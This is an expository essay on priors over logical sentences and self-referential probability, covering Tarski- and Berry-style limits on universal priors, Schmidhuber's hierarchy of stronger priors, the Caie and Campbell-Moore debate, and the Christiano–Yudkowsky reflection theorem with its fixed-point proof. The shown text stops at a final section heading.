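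The device's answers form an infinite list with one bit for each sentence. If set theory could define this list, it could express the property "bit number x of the list is 0". The diagonal lemma would then give a sentence G that is true exactly when its own bit is 0. But a bit of 0 means the sentence is false, so G would be true exactly when it is false. So set theory cannot define the list. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth, and it holds for any language L that can express basic arithmetic. A prior over descriptions in L therefore gives probability zero to a device that decides truth in L.

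Priors over sentences, such as Demski's, are less restricted because they don't require the device's answers to have a definition. Suppose the language has a spare symbol T that no axiom mentions. A single sentence can then state that T behaves like truth in arithmetic: T holds of "A and B" when it holds of both parts, it holds of "not A" when it does not hold of A, and so on for each way of building a sentence. This sentence is true of the natural numbers if T stands for arithmetical truth, so it is consistent and Demski's prior gives it a positive probability. But T covers only sentences that don't contain T. Requiring T to be right about sentences that do contain it leads to the same contradiction as before.

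### The Berry argument

Tarski's theorem concerns infinite lists, but a similar result holds for single integers. Berry's paradox arises from phrases such as "the smallest integer not definable in a given number of words", which seem to define an integer in fewer words than it needs. *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) replaces "not definable" with "improbable". Let P assign the integers 0, 1, 2 and so on probabilities that sum to at most 1.

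1. For each n, let xₙ be the least integer with a probability below 2^(−2ⁿ). Such an integer exists because at most 2^(2ⁿ) integers can have that probability or more.
2. Suppose a language L can define P. Then L can also express "the least x with P(x) below 2^(−2ⁿ)". This takes a fixed number of bits c, which includes the definition of P, and at most about 2 log n further bits to specify n.
3. Suppose also that P is universal over L, meaning that P(x) is always at least some positive constant k times 2 to the power of minus the length of x's shortest description in L. Then P(xₙ) is at least k × 2^(−c)/n².
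4. But P(xₙ) is below 2^(−2ⁿ), which shrinks far faster than 1/n². For large n, the two bounds contradict each other.

For example, suppose c is 1,000 and k is 1. At n = 20, universality would require P(xₙ) to be at least about 2^(−1009), but P(xₙ) is by definition below 2^(−1,048,576).

The argument proves that no prior is universal over a language that can define it, but it doesn't rule out a universal prior over L. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) notes that every countable class of distributions has a mixture that dominates all of them. The mixture gives each distribution a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. L has countably many descriptions, so a universal prior over L exists, but L cannot define it. M is universal over programs, but because it is definable in arithmetic, it is not universal over arithmetical definitions.

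Arithmetic can also define Demski's prior, yet this prior meets the length bound for every consistent sentence. Let c now be a name that no axiom constrains, and let P(x) be the prior probability of "c = x". The short sentence "c is the least integer with P below 2^(−2ⁿ)" meets this bound, but a theory drawn at random may contain false statements about the values of P, and so about which integer the sentence describes.

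### Replies

The theorem is about definitions, and a definition need not provide a way to compute what it defines. The theorem therefore applies even if nobody can compute xₙ from its description, which is the most direct objection to it. A commenter raises this objection under the post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, which restates both arguments. The commenter is right that xₙ can't be computed when P is M, since finding it would take exact knowledge of M's values. The fact that xₙ can't be computed also explains how M can be universal over programs and still give xₙ very little probability.

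The remaining disagreement is about which descriptions deserve weight. The post's author asks how we could be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a device that finds xₙ and shows it to us. Another commenter concludes from the argument that some short descriptions don't deserve a high probability. That position is consistent, but it gives up on making the prior universal over definitions.

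Other commenters object that a description of x has to include a description of P, which may be very long. This objection defeats Dai's first version of the argument, which used a single threshold of 1/(3 ↑³ 3), or 1 divided by a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s. If P's definition is long enough, the weight x deserves may be smaller than that threshold. But the objection fails against a sequence of thresholds, because the length of P's definition is part of c, and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds c + 2 log n however large c is. When Demski asked whether dominance alone was enough for the argument, Dai also switched to a sequence of thresholds and used it to construct a distribution that P does not dominate.

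A more serious reply is that M can learn to rely on the halting box without containing the hypothesis that it is one. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes how this works if we run each program after the box answers and watch what it does. One computable strategy is to predict that a program will run forever if that is the box's answer, and otherwise to give it a small chance of halting at each step, with a fallback in case the aliens are lying. This strategy only reads the box's answers and doesn't have to produce them, so M includes it and will learn to follow it if the box is reliable. M then predicts what the programs will do about as well as someone who believes the aliens. Similarly, in the raven example, a reasoner could become almost certain of each next case without becoming certain of the law.

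Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a general version of this point in reply to Dai. On his view, M is meant to match any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about uncomputable things, and using it doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. Dominance guarantees this match to within a fixed number of bits of logarithmic loss, whatever the world is like.

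Goertzel (2005), in *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, goes further and argues that a finite mind can never have evidence that separates "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources", so it should give the two the same probability. He seems right about the evidence. For every k, M includes a hypothesis under which the box is right about the first 2^k programs, and no finite test can distinguish all of these from a true halting box. But the two claims need not have equal probabilities, since a prior can treat them differently before any test.

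Dai looked for cases in which missing these hypotheses leads to worse predictions. In one, an opponent who can compute M always chooses the bit that is less likely according to M, as in Putnam's argument. M's best guess is wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right whenever M gives 1 the higher probability, which Dai expected to happen infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that M's guarantee concerns logarithmic loss, not the number of correct guesses. He expected M's probabilities to approach 1/2, so that M's total logarithmic loss would be only finitely greater than that of someone who treated the bits as fair coin tosses.

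Dai's other example has no opponent and uses the busy beaver function BB, where BB(n) is roughly the largest number that a halting program of size n can produce. BB grows faster than any computable function. The bit sequence is BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever the next bit is, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

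A person can prove, without being able to compute BB, that always betting on 1 is better in the long run than always betting on 0. The runs of ones soon become so long that the small payments add up to far more than 1 before the next zero. A bettor who uses M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Dai argues that this happens in every round that is easy to describe from the earlier rounds, such as the round whose number is twice that of the last zero, so the bettor would keep losing a little in every run forever.

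This argument is not a proof, because it treats M's probability for the next bit as depending only on the length of the shortest description. Hutter warns that such reasoning fails when bits arrive one at a time. Dai also doesn't rule out that M would learn, over many runs, that zeros never occur in such rounds. Yudkowsky's reply therefore holds for prediction, and the example leaves open whether the reply also holds for decisions.

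Another reply applies only to the truth-deciding device. If the device had to answer every question about the universe that contains it, we could ask whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither answer would be correct. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* concludes that such a device is impossible and should get probability zero. The post's author replies that the device only has to decide the sentences of L. A full description of a universe that contains the device would need a richer language, and L has no sentence that asks what the device will answer. This seems correct. The halting box also avoids the problem, because it judges only ordinary programs, which cannot consult it, so neither argument needs a device that answers every question about its own universe.

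### Stronger priors

Another commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that if we found a halting box, we should redefine "computable" to include its output. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a Bayesian reasoner would have needed a stronger prior from the start.

Jürgen Schmidhuber constructs several such priors in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. M uses machines that can never change a bit they have printed. Schmidhuber also considers machines that may revise their output as long as each new version comes later in alphabetical order (with 0 before 1). Such a machine can print the answers of the halting box by starting with a 0 for each program and changing it to a 1 if the program halts. Every bit is eventually correct, although nobody can say in general when it is final.

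Feeding coin tosses to a universal machine of this type gives a prior that dominates M and includes the halting box. It also gives certain other sequences much higher probability than M does. One example is the binary digits of Ω, the probability that a fixed universal machine halts on random input. M gives the first n digits a probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ, because no ordinary program can compress them by more than a fixed number of bits. A short revising program can approach Ω from below, so the new prior gives the first n digits at least a fixed positive probability for every n. The prior is still computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print estimates that converge to its values.

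Schmidhuber's most general machines may revise their output freely, like the programs in Demski's M′3. They describe more sequences still, but the resulting prior, like M′3, is not computable even in the limit. He proves that no machine of this type can determine, even in the limit, which programs settle on a final output. A box that answers this question is therefore the next missing hypothesis. Definitions in arithmetic cover that box, and the sequence of priors continues from there:

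| What the prior counts | A box it includes | A box it gives probability zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (M) | Decides which numbers are prime | Decides which programs halt |
| Programs that may revise their output freely | Decides which programs halt | Decides which revising programs settle |
| Definitions in arithmetic | Decides which revising programs settle | Decides truth in arithmetic |
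| Definitions in set theory | Decides truth in arithmetic | Decides truth in set theory |

Hutter gives a rigorous proof in the style of the Berry argument that applies to different levels of computability. Divide the positive integers into blocks (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on), so that the nth block has 2ⁿ⁻¹ members. The probabilities in a block add up to at most 1, so its least likely member has probability at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ under P. Let Q give that member probability 1/(n(n + 1)) and the rest of the block zero. These values add up to 1 over all blocks. In block 20, the chosen integer has probability at most 1/524,288 under P and exactly 1/420 under Q. The chosen integer's probability under P divided by its probability under Q goes to zero as n grows, so P does not dominate Q.

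If a program can compute P exactly, another program can compute Q, so no computable prior dominates all computable distributions. The proof still works if every program has a halting box. The priors that programs with a halting box can compute to any accuracy are the same priors that ordinary programs can compute in the limit, so no prior computable in the limit dominates all the others.

M fails to dominate Q, even though it dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below and belongs to that class itself. This is not a contradiction, because Q is outside the class. As the estimates of M rise, a different member of a block may become the least likely one, and the weight already given to the old member would have to be taken back. The estimates of Q can therefore fall as well as rise, but Q is still computable in the limit.

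Schmidhuber suggests looking for further classes of machines whose output always settles, and doubts that there is a most powerful one. We could also mix the priors of all the levels in the table, or of any countable series of levels. But a language that can define the whole series can also define the mixture, so the Berry argument applies to the mixture.

Demski first responded that the integer in Dai's argument might be ill-defined, because its definition refers to every level at once. Dai replied that for any particular P, the integer is definable at most one level above P. Demski's difficulty arises only in a statement about all definable priors together. For any single proposed prior, the argument yields an integer to which that prior assigns too little probability. Demski agreed, and expected any real solution to the standard paradoxes of self-reference to apply to this one too.

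Demski also adopted a more modest goal in response to Yudkowsky. Any reasoner we could build would use a computable approximation of its prior, and no such approximation can dominate M. A stronger prior might still have useful properties that M lacks. His example was the ability to recognise a halting box explicitly, given enough evidence.

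## What goes wrong when a sentence mentions its own probability?

Suppose the language of arithmetic has an extra symbol P for the reasoner's own prior. The diagonal lemma then provides a liar-type sentence G that is provably equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1/2". If the reasoner is coherent and certain of its own exact probabilities, no value for G fits:

- Suppose G has probability 1/2 or more. The reasoner is certain of this, so it gives probability 1 to "the probability of G is at least 1/2". That sentence is equivalent to "not G", so G has probability 0, which is not 1/2 or more.
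- Suppose G has a probability below 1/2. The reasoner is certain of this too. But "the probability of G is below 1/2" is equivalent to G, so G has probability 1, which is not below 1/2.

The argument also works with a weaker premise than full certainty, which Schechter describes in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. The reasoner only has to give a probability above 1/2 to the true answer about which side of 1/2 its probability for G is on. In the first case, "not G" then has a probability above 1/2, so G has a probability below 1/2. In the second case, G has a probability above 1/2.

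*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an everyday version from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot fake this. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her *credence* (degree of belief) that she will get it is below 1/2. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should not believe that the outcome depends on her credence in this way. This reply does not work for G, because the equivalence can be proved in arithmetic.

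### Coherence without self-knowledge

A coherent prior can still cover sentences about itself. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1/2". If no axiom constrains the symbol P, then G and "not G" are both consistent with arithmetic. Demski's process can treat P like any other symbol and draw complete theories at random, so its probabilities are coherent. P(G) is below 1/2 in the theories that contain G and at least 1/2 in the others, but nothing makes these values match the probability that the process assigns to G.

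If the process gives G a probability of only 0.3, then G is true. If it gives G a probability of 0.7, then G is false, and the reasoner gives "not G" a probability of only 0.3. Whatever probability G gets, a coherent reasoner gives at most 1/2 to the true claim about which side of 1/2 that probability is on.

The contradiction therefore needs two premises, coherence and accurate self-knowledge. If no program can compute a reasoner's prior, we should expect the reasoner to lack some self-knowledge. But G shows that it would still lack some even with more computing power.

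### Caie's argument for incoherence

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that coherence is the premise to give up. One of his arguments starts from a premise about introspection. As Schechter states it, there could be a rational thinker who can tell, for any sentence, whether their credence in it is at least 1/2. By the argument above, that thinker is incoherent, so rationality cannot require coherence.

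Caie's other argument concerns accuracy. We can measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one) and adding up the results. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower total in every possible world. In *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, Dethier calls this style of argument the best and most popular case for obeying the probability axioms, but notes that it covers only classically consistent worlds.

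Caie objects that the comparison includes worlds that could not be actual if the thinker had the credences in question. On his norm, only the inaccuracy the credences would actually have matters. For G and "not G", the totals are:

| Credence in G | Credence in "not G" | Inaccuracy if G is true | Inaccuracy if G is false | Actual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 (G is false) |
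| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 (G is true) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (G is false) |

The second row is less inaccurate than the first in both worlds, so by the standard argument a thinker should move from the first row to the second. But a thinker who does so lowers their credence in G below 1/2, which makes G true and raises their actual inaccuracy from 0.25 to 1.125.

No credences do better than the first row. A credence of 1/2 or more makes G false, so it is off by at least 1/2, and a lower credence makes G true, so it is off by more than 1/2. Either way, G adds at least 0.25 to the total inaccuracy. The best response gives G exactly 1/2 and "not G" its true value of 1. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 3/2, but the best coherent pair is twice as inaccurate.

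Caie later gave a similar argument about *calibration*, the requirement that a quarter of the claims held with credence 1/4 be true, and so on for other values. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains why it makes little sense to apply this to a single claim. Someone with credence 1/4 that a particular card belongs to a given suit, and no views about other cards, would have to change that credence to 0 or 1 to be calibrated. The usual remedy is to imagine adding more claims of the same kind. This doesn't help with G, because sentences like G are all false if held with credence 1/2 or more and all true if held with less.

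### Campbell-Moore's reply

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in her dissertation. She accepts that his norm leads to incoherence, but argues that its other consequences are bad enough to reject it. For example, the norm can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. A thinker who has credences only in G and "not not G" minimizes actual inaccuracy by giving G a credence of 1/2 and "not not G" a credence of 0.

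The norm can require negative credences. Let E be equivalent to "the credence in E is above −0.1 and below 1/2". Any credence of at least 0 but below 1/2 makes E true and is off by more than 1/2, while a credence of 1/2 or more makes E false and is off by at least 1/2. A credence of −0.1 makes E false and is off by only 0.1, the smallest error possible. Campbell-Moore also shows that what the norm requires depends on how we measure inaccuracy.

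She suggests that thinkers should instead judge possible credences by the inaccuracy they expect given their current ones. If the current credence in G is p, the expected inaccuracy of a credence x is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is lowest when x equals p, so coherent thinkers have no reason to change their credence. But this calculation leaves out how a new credence would affect whether G is true. Thinkers who also knew their own credences would expect G to be false whenever their credence in it was 1/2 or more, and true whenever it was lower, and neither expectation would be stable.

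A related problem affects the betting argument for coherence. Suppose someone treats their credence in G as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if G is true. If their credence is 0.6, G is false, so they lose 0.6 by buying the ticket. If their credence is 0.4, G is true, so they also lose 0.6 by selling the ticket for 0.4 and paying out 1. A bookmaker who knows their credence can win whatever its value, even if their credences are coherent. Campbell-Moore concludes that people should not bet at their credences in such cases. At a credence of 0.6, for example, the ticket is worthless, so its fair price is 0.

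Her reply defends coherence but does not make it compatible with exact self-knowledge. Giving up some self-knowledge seems less harmful than giving up coherence. Roush argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even large errors about one's own beliefs need not lead to a sure loss, if one's beliefs and one's beliefs about them are related in the right way. Incoherence, by contrast, would undermine the constraints that connect the probabilities of different sentences. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) proposes a third response, suspending judgment about sentences like G.

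### Sentences without a sharp probability

We could also ban sentences like G. One way is to use a series of languages, each of which can mention only the probabilities of sentences in earlier languages. Another is to treat "the probability of … is at least 1/2" as a connective like "not", which attaches to a sentence rather than to the sentence's number.

In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) objects that such languages cannot easily express general claims like "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extreme degrees of belief". Ordinary speech can also produce self-reference by accident, as when an election candidate announces that he has little confidence in whatever the next Prime Minister says today, not knowing that he will win.

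Her own solution keeps the sentences but does not give all of them sharp probabilities. She adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. In each possible world of the model, weights on all the worlds represent the reasoner's beliefs. In her example, a ball is drawn from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and the reasoner learns only whether it is yellow. This gives three worlds. In the yellow world, the reasoner gives that world weight 1. In the blue and red worlds, the reasoner gives each of those two worlds weight 1/2.

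The theory then evaluates sentences in stages:

1. The facts of each world decide the sentences that don't mention truth or probability. For example, "the ball is blue" is true only in the blue world.
2. "The probability of A is at least r" becomes true in a world if the worlds where A already counts as true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false if the worlds where A already counts as false have a total weight above 1 − r.
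3. Repeat, using the new results, until nothing changes.

In the blue world, "the probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true soon after "the ball is blue" has a truth value in every world. "It is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true one stage later. Once a sentence becomes true or false, its truth value never changes.

G starts with no truth value in any world. It can become true in a world only if the worlds where it is already false have a total weight above 1/2, and it can become false only if the worlds where it is already true have a total weight of at least 1/2. Both totals are 0, so G has no truth value at any later stage.

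The lowest possible probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it counts as true, and the highest is 1 minus the total weight of the worlds where it counts as false. For G, the range is 0 to 1. "0 = 0 or G" still has probability 1, because its first part is true. But "G or not G" also has the range 0 to 1, because a disjunction counts as true only if one of its parts does. The theory therefore gives up the rule that every logical truth has probability 1.

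This allows a form of introspection. If it is *true* that the probability of A is at least r, then the reasoner is certain of this, and likewise for the negation. The case analysis of G no longer leads to a contradiction, because neither of its starting assumptions counts as true.

The reasoner can give G a sharp value if it is wrong about itself. Suppose G is true in one world and false in another, and in each world the reasoner is certain it is in the other. In the first world, it gives G probability 0, so G is true. In the second, it gives G probability 1, so G is false. The reasoner is wrong about its own probabilities in both worlds, because in the first it is certain that it gives G probability 1, and in the second it is certain that it gives G probability 0.

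Campbell-Moore finally converts the result into a classical model in which a claim about truth or probability is false unless it has become true. Both "the probability of G is at least 1/2" and "the probability of G is below 1/2" are therefore false in this model. G is equivalent to the second claim, so "not G" holds in the model, although neither G nor "not G" counts as true in the theory.

If the weights on worlds are countably additive, the ranges satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition. But then, as before, every arithmetical truth has probability 1, so a prior that weighted these worlds by length would be dogmatic.

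Her dissertation develops two alternatives. One counts a sentence as true if it is true under every admissible way of settling the open sentences. "G or not G" then has probability 1, although G still has no sharp value. The other is a revision theory, which keeps ordinary probabilities but never gives G a final truth value. In one version, a sentence's probability is the share of stages so far at which it was true. If G is true at the first stage, its share is 1, so it is false at the second. The share is then 1/2, so G is false again at the third. The share then falls to 1/3, so G is true at the fourth. The share approaches 1/2, but G keeps changing between true and false.

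### Choosing the axioms

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, keep classical logic and sharp probabilities, and ask which principles about P can be axioms. Two look harmless:

- *Factivity*: if A has probability 1, then A is true.
- *Necessitation*: once the theory proves A, it may conclude that A has probability 1.

Factivity and Necessitation are inconsistent together. Let L be equivalent to "the probability of L is not 1". If L had probability 1, then by Factivity it would be true, so its probability would not be 1. The theory therefore proves that L does not have probability 1, and so proves L. By Necessitation, it also proves that L has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

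Cieśliński and colleagues keep Necessitation. They argue that probability 1 is not the same as truth, and that it seems natural to give probability 1 to some simple observations that could have been false. Their basic theory, RKf, combines Necessitation with the usual rules for "or" and "not". It is consistent, and all its theorems can be true of the ordinary natural numbers, but many natural additions make it inconsistent.

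| Principle added to RKf as an axiom | Result |
|---|---|
| If A has probability 1, the reasoner is certain that it does | Inconsistent |
| If A has a probability below 1, the reasoner is certain that it does | Inconsistent |
| If the reasoner is certain that A has a probability below 1, it does | Inconsistent |
| If the reasoner is certain that A has probability 1, it does | Consistent |
| Every theorem of the extended theory has probability 1 | Inconsistent |

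The first and third additions fail for the same reason as Factivity. Each lets the theory prove that L does not have probability 1, which is L itself, and Necessitation then gives L probability 1. The second addition lets the theory prove the opposite. If L had a probability below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of L, which is equivalent to it. The theory therefore proves that L has probability 1, which is equivalent to "not L". Necessitation then gives "not L" probability 1, so L has probability 0, which contradicts its having probability 1. The last row is more surprising, because Necessitation already gives every theorem probability 1, yet the theory cannot include the general statement that this always happens.

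These results are about axioms, and Necessitation makes the reasoner certain of every axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the results leave open whether the first principle could hold in some models without being an axiom. The difference between holding and being an axiom matters for length-based priors. A non-dogmatic prior gives probability 1 only to theorems, so if its axioms are true, Factivity holds for it. But the reasoner cannot be certain of this for every sentence, because for L, Factivity is the claim "if L has probability 1, then L", which is equivalent to L.

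They also study a stronger theory, RKσ, which includes the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It is consistent but *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that for some property F, it proves that 0 has F, 1 has F, and so on for every number, but also that some number lacks F. It therefore cannot be true of the ordinary natural numbers. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction, and recommend RKf as the background for further work.

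### A paradox for rational reflection

Philosophers use the name *rational reflection* for a principle about conditional probability. It requires the probability of A, given that the rational probability of A is r, to be r. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this cannot be added to RKf when the rational probabilities are the reasoner's own. Many philosophers already reject the principle for other reasons, but Schechter derives a paradox from a much weaker one:

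The probability of "A is true, and the rational probability of A is 0" is 0.

This resembles the idea behind Moore's paradox, that there is something wrong with believing "it is raining, and I don't believe that it is raining". Now let Z be equivalent to "the rational probability of Z is 0". The argument has four steps:

1. By the principle, "Z, and the rational probability of Z is 0" has probability 0.
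2. The second half of this sentence is equivalent to Z, so "Z and Z" has probability 0, and so does Z.
3. That is what Z is equivalent to, so we have proved Z.
4. A sentence we have proved should not have probability 0, which is a contradiction.

Unlike the paradox about G, this one doesn't require dividing into cases, assuming that the reasoner can tell which side of 1/2 its probability is on, or using the rule that "A or not A" is always true. Giving up that rule is therefore not enough to escape it. A Kripke-style theory can still respond by restricting the principle to sentences that have sharp rational probabilities, but it must then deny that every meaningful sentence has one.

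Another response is to accept the contradiction and use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Schechter objects that a similar argument, using a slightly different reflection principle, would then prove that every sentence has rational probability 1. He thinks the best response may be to reject the weak principle, but that this would mean giving up the search for an acceptable principle of this kind.

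Unlike the argument about G, the paradox assumes that the reasoner gives the reflection principle itself some credence, because step 4 treats a proof that uses the principle as a reason for confidence in Z. If we require only that the prior obey the principle, there is no contradiction. A coherent prior can give Z probability 0, which makes Z true even though the prior rules it out.

A non-dogmatic prior cannot do this. Z is consistent with arithmetic when no axiom constrains P, so Demski's prior gives it a positive probability. Since Z is equivalent to "Z, and the probability of Z is 0", the prior gives that sentence the same positive probability and violates even Schechter's weak principle. The violation may be very small, because the length bound only guarantees that a 200-bit sentence has a probability of at least about 2⁻²⁰⁰. Paul Christiano and colleagues instead keep coherence and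 weaken self-knowledge. They require certainty only about open intervals that contain the true probability.

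## Can a prior be coherent and nearly right about its own values?

A coherent prior can assign probability 1 to true statements of its own values, as long as those statements allow some margin of error, however small. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved this in 2013. But such a prior always violates the Gaifman condition, and it gives some short, consistent sentences far less probability than the length bound requires.

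The theorem starts with consistent axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, and adds a symbol P that the axioms do not mention. Some coherent prior over the sentences of the larger language then satisfies the *reflection principle*. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The first half refers to the probability the prior actually gives A. The quoted part is a sentence of the language, in which P is only a symbol. If the prior gives A probability 0.6180339…, it gives probability 1 to "0.61 < P(A) < 0.62", to "0.6180 < P(A) < 0.6181", and so on.

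The principle also has a converse. If the prior gives positive probability to "P(A) is at least a and at most b", then that claim is true. Otherwise P(A) would be below a or above b, and the prior would give that fact probability 1. One commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the theorem, called the converse the strangest part of the result. Another asked whether a prior could satisfy the principle trivially by giving probability 1 to every claim about its own values. It cannot, because claims that place the same value in two separate intervals contradict each other.

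MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the theorem as a loophole in Tarski's result that a language cannot define its own truth. The language still has no truth predicate, but it has a symbol for probability that is accurate to within any margin.

### A liar-type sentence with threshold 0.3

Yudkowsky's example is the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Let G be provably equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". Coherence and reflection together leave only one possible value for G:

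- If P(G) were above 0.3, the prior would be certain that it was. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) were below 0.3, the prior would be certain of that too. This is what G is equivalent to, so P(G) would be 1.

So P(G) is exactly 0.3. This causes no contradiction, because every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it. The prior assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.3 and 0.7 to the claim that it is 0.3 or more.

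If the principle also covered closed intervals, which include their endpoints, the prior would have to be certain that P(G) is at least 0.3, and would then give G probability 0. No coherent prior can therefore satisfy the principle for all closed intervals. One of the authors mentioned in the discussion that they had tried closed intervals without success, but was happy to leave them out, and compared this to programmers' habit of never relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

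Sentences like G also keep the theorem from being trivial. An early draft mistakenly stated the principle only for sentences without the symbol P. A reader pointed out that a prior that assigns only 0 and 1 could satisfy that version. The proof already covered all sentences, including a liar-type sentence with threshold 1/2. That sentence must have probability 1/2, which rules out such a prior.

### The fixed-point proof

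For any coherent prior P, let R(P) be the list of all sentences of the form "a < P(A) < b" that are true of P. Let f(P) be the set of coherent priors that give probability 1 to every sentence on this list. The priors in f(P) are right about P, to within any margin, but may be wrong about themselves. A prior P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when P belongs to f(P).

The sentence G with threshold 0.3 shows how such a prior can exist:

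| Probability P gives G | What the priors in f(P) are certain of | Probabilities they can give G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | P(G) is below 0.3, so G is true | 1 |
| 0.3 | P(G) is as close to 0.3 as we like | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 | P(G) is above 0.3, so G is false | 0 |

Only 0.3 is one of the probabilities that it itself allows. An ordinary function that jumped from 1 to 0 could skip over such a point, but here 0.3 allows every probability from 0 to 1, so there is no gap.

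*Kakutani's fixed-point theorem* extends this reasoning to all sentences at once. It applies to a rule f that assigns a set of points to each point of some space, and it guarantees a point that belongs to its own set if four conditions hold:

1. The space is convex and compact. A coherent prior is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each sentence. Any weighted average of two coherent priors is coherent, which makes the space convex. Every sequence of coherent priors has a subsequence that converges on every sentence, and the limit is also coherent, because each coherence condition involves only a few values.
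2. No set f(P) is empty. Take any model of the axioms and let the symbol P stand for the prior P itself. Every sentence in R(P) is then true. The prior that gives 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to the rest is coherent, so it belongs to f(P).
3. Each set f(P) is convex. If two priors are certain of every sentence in R(P), so is any weighted average of them.
4. The graph of f is closed. Suppose that priors P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qᵢ belongs to f(Pᵢ). Then Q must belong to f(P). If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pᵢ(A) from some point on. From then on, Qᵢ gives probability 1 to "a < P(A) < b", and therefore so does Q.

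The fourth condition fails for closed intervals. The values 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001, … all lie outside the closed interval from 0 to 0.3, but they converge to 0.3, which lies inside it. Kakutani's original theorem covers only spaces with finitely many dimensions. The space here has one dimension for each sentence, so the proof needs an extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

### What the theorem leaves open

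The proof shows that a reflective prior exists but not how to construct one. No program can compute one, because no program can compute any coherent prior over arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, describes a reflective prior that a program with a halting box can compute. An ordinary program can therefore approach this prior in the limit.

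In that construction, a formula of arithmetic defines the prior and replaces the symbol P. The axioms might then prove something about the formula that contradicts R(P), which would make f(P) empty. To prevent this, the definition begins with a search for a proof that rules out some finite list of statements about the prior's values. If the search finds such a proof, the definition outputs values that fit the ruled-out statements. The axioms could verify this, so they would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, they therefore cannot rule out any finite list of such statements, and f(P) is never empty.

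The second part of the definition uses the halting box to list a complete theory that describes a coherent, reflective prior, and then reads the prior's values from it to any precision. The drawback is that the axioms can prove very little about the prior that the formula defines. A commenter replied that this may not matter, since a reasoner could still learn about its own values by conditioning on observations of them.

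The theorem also doesn't determine which reflective prior to use, and nothing in it favours shorter or simpler hypotheses. Campbell-Moore gives an example, adapted from Jennifer Carr, in which a reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if you give this a probability of at least 1/2. A corresponding sentence H is equivalent to "P(H) is at least 1/2". Reflective priors can give H probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Either extreme is self-confirming, and at 1/2 the prior gives probability 1/2 to the statement that P(H) is at least 1/2.

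Some conditional probabilities are even less constrained. Suppose G is now equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1", and an agent must choose between a safe payment of 5 and a bet that pays 10 if G is false and nothing otherwise. Reflection gives G probability 0.1, so the bet should be worth 9 on average. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out that a reflective prior can still lead the agent to take the 5.

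If the prior assigns probability 1 to the agent refusing the bet, then it assigns probability 0 to "the agent bets" and to "the agent bets and G is true". By reflection, it also assigns probability 1 to both of these values being below 1/n, for every n, but this does not constrain their ratio. The prior may imply that this ratio, the probability of G given that the agent bets, is above 1/2. An agent that uses this ratio values the bet at less than 5 and refuses it, so the prior's prediction is correct.

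The theorem also requires the axioms to be fixed before the symbol P is added, so as first stated it covers Peano arithmetic's induction axioms only for formulas without P. A participant in the discussion proposed allowing P in the axioms whenever they remain consistent with R(P) for every coherent P, and one of the authors agreed that this would work. Induction meets this condition because it holds for every property of the ordinary natural numbers, including those that involve P.

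The second step of the proof can fail for other axioms. In set theory, for example, one might want an axiom saying that there is a set S such that, for every x, "x is in S" is as probable as "x is not in x". When x is S, this requires "S is in S" to have probability 1/2. Most coherent priors give it some other value, so the step fails for them.

### Why the prior cannot believe in its own reflection

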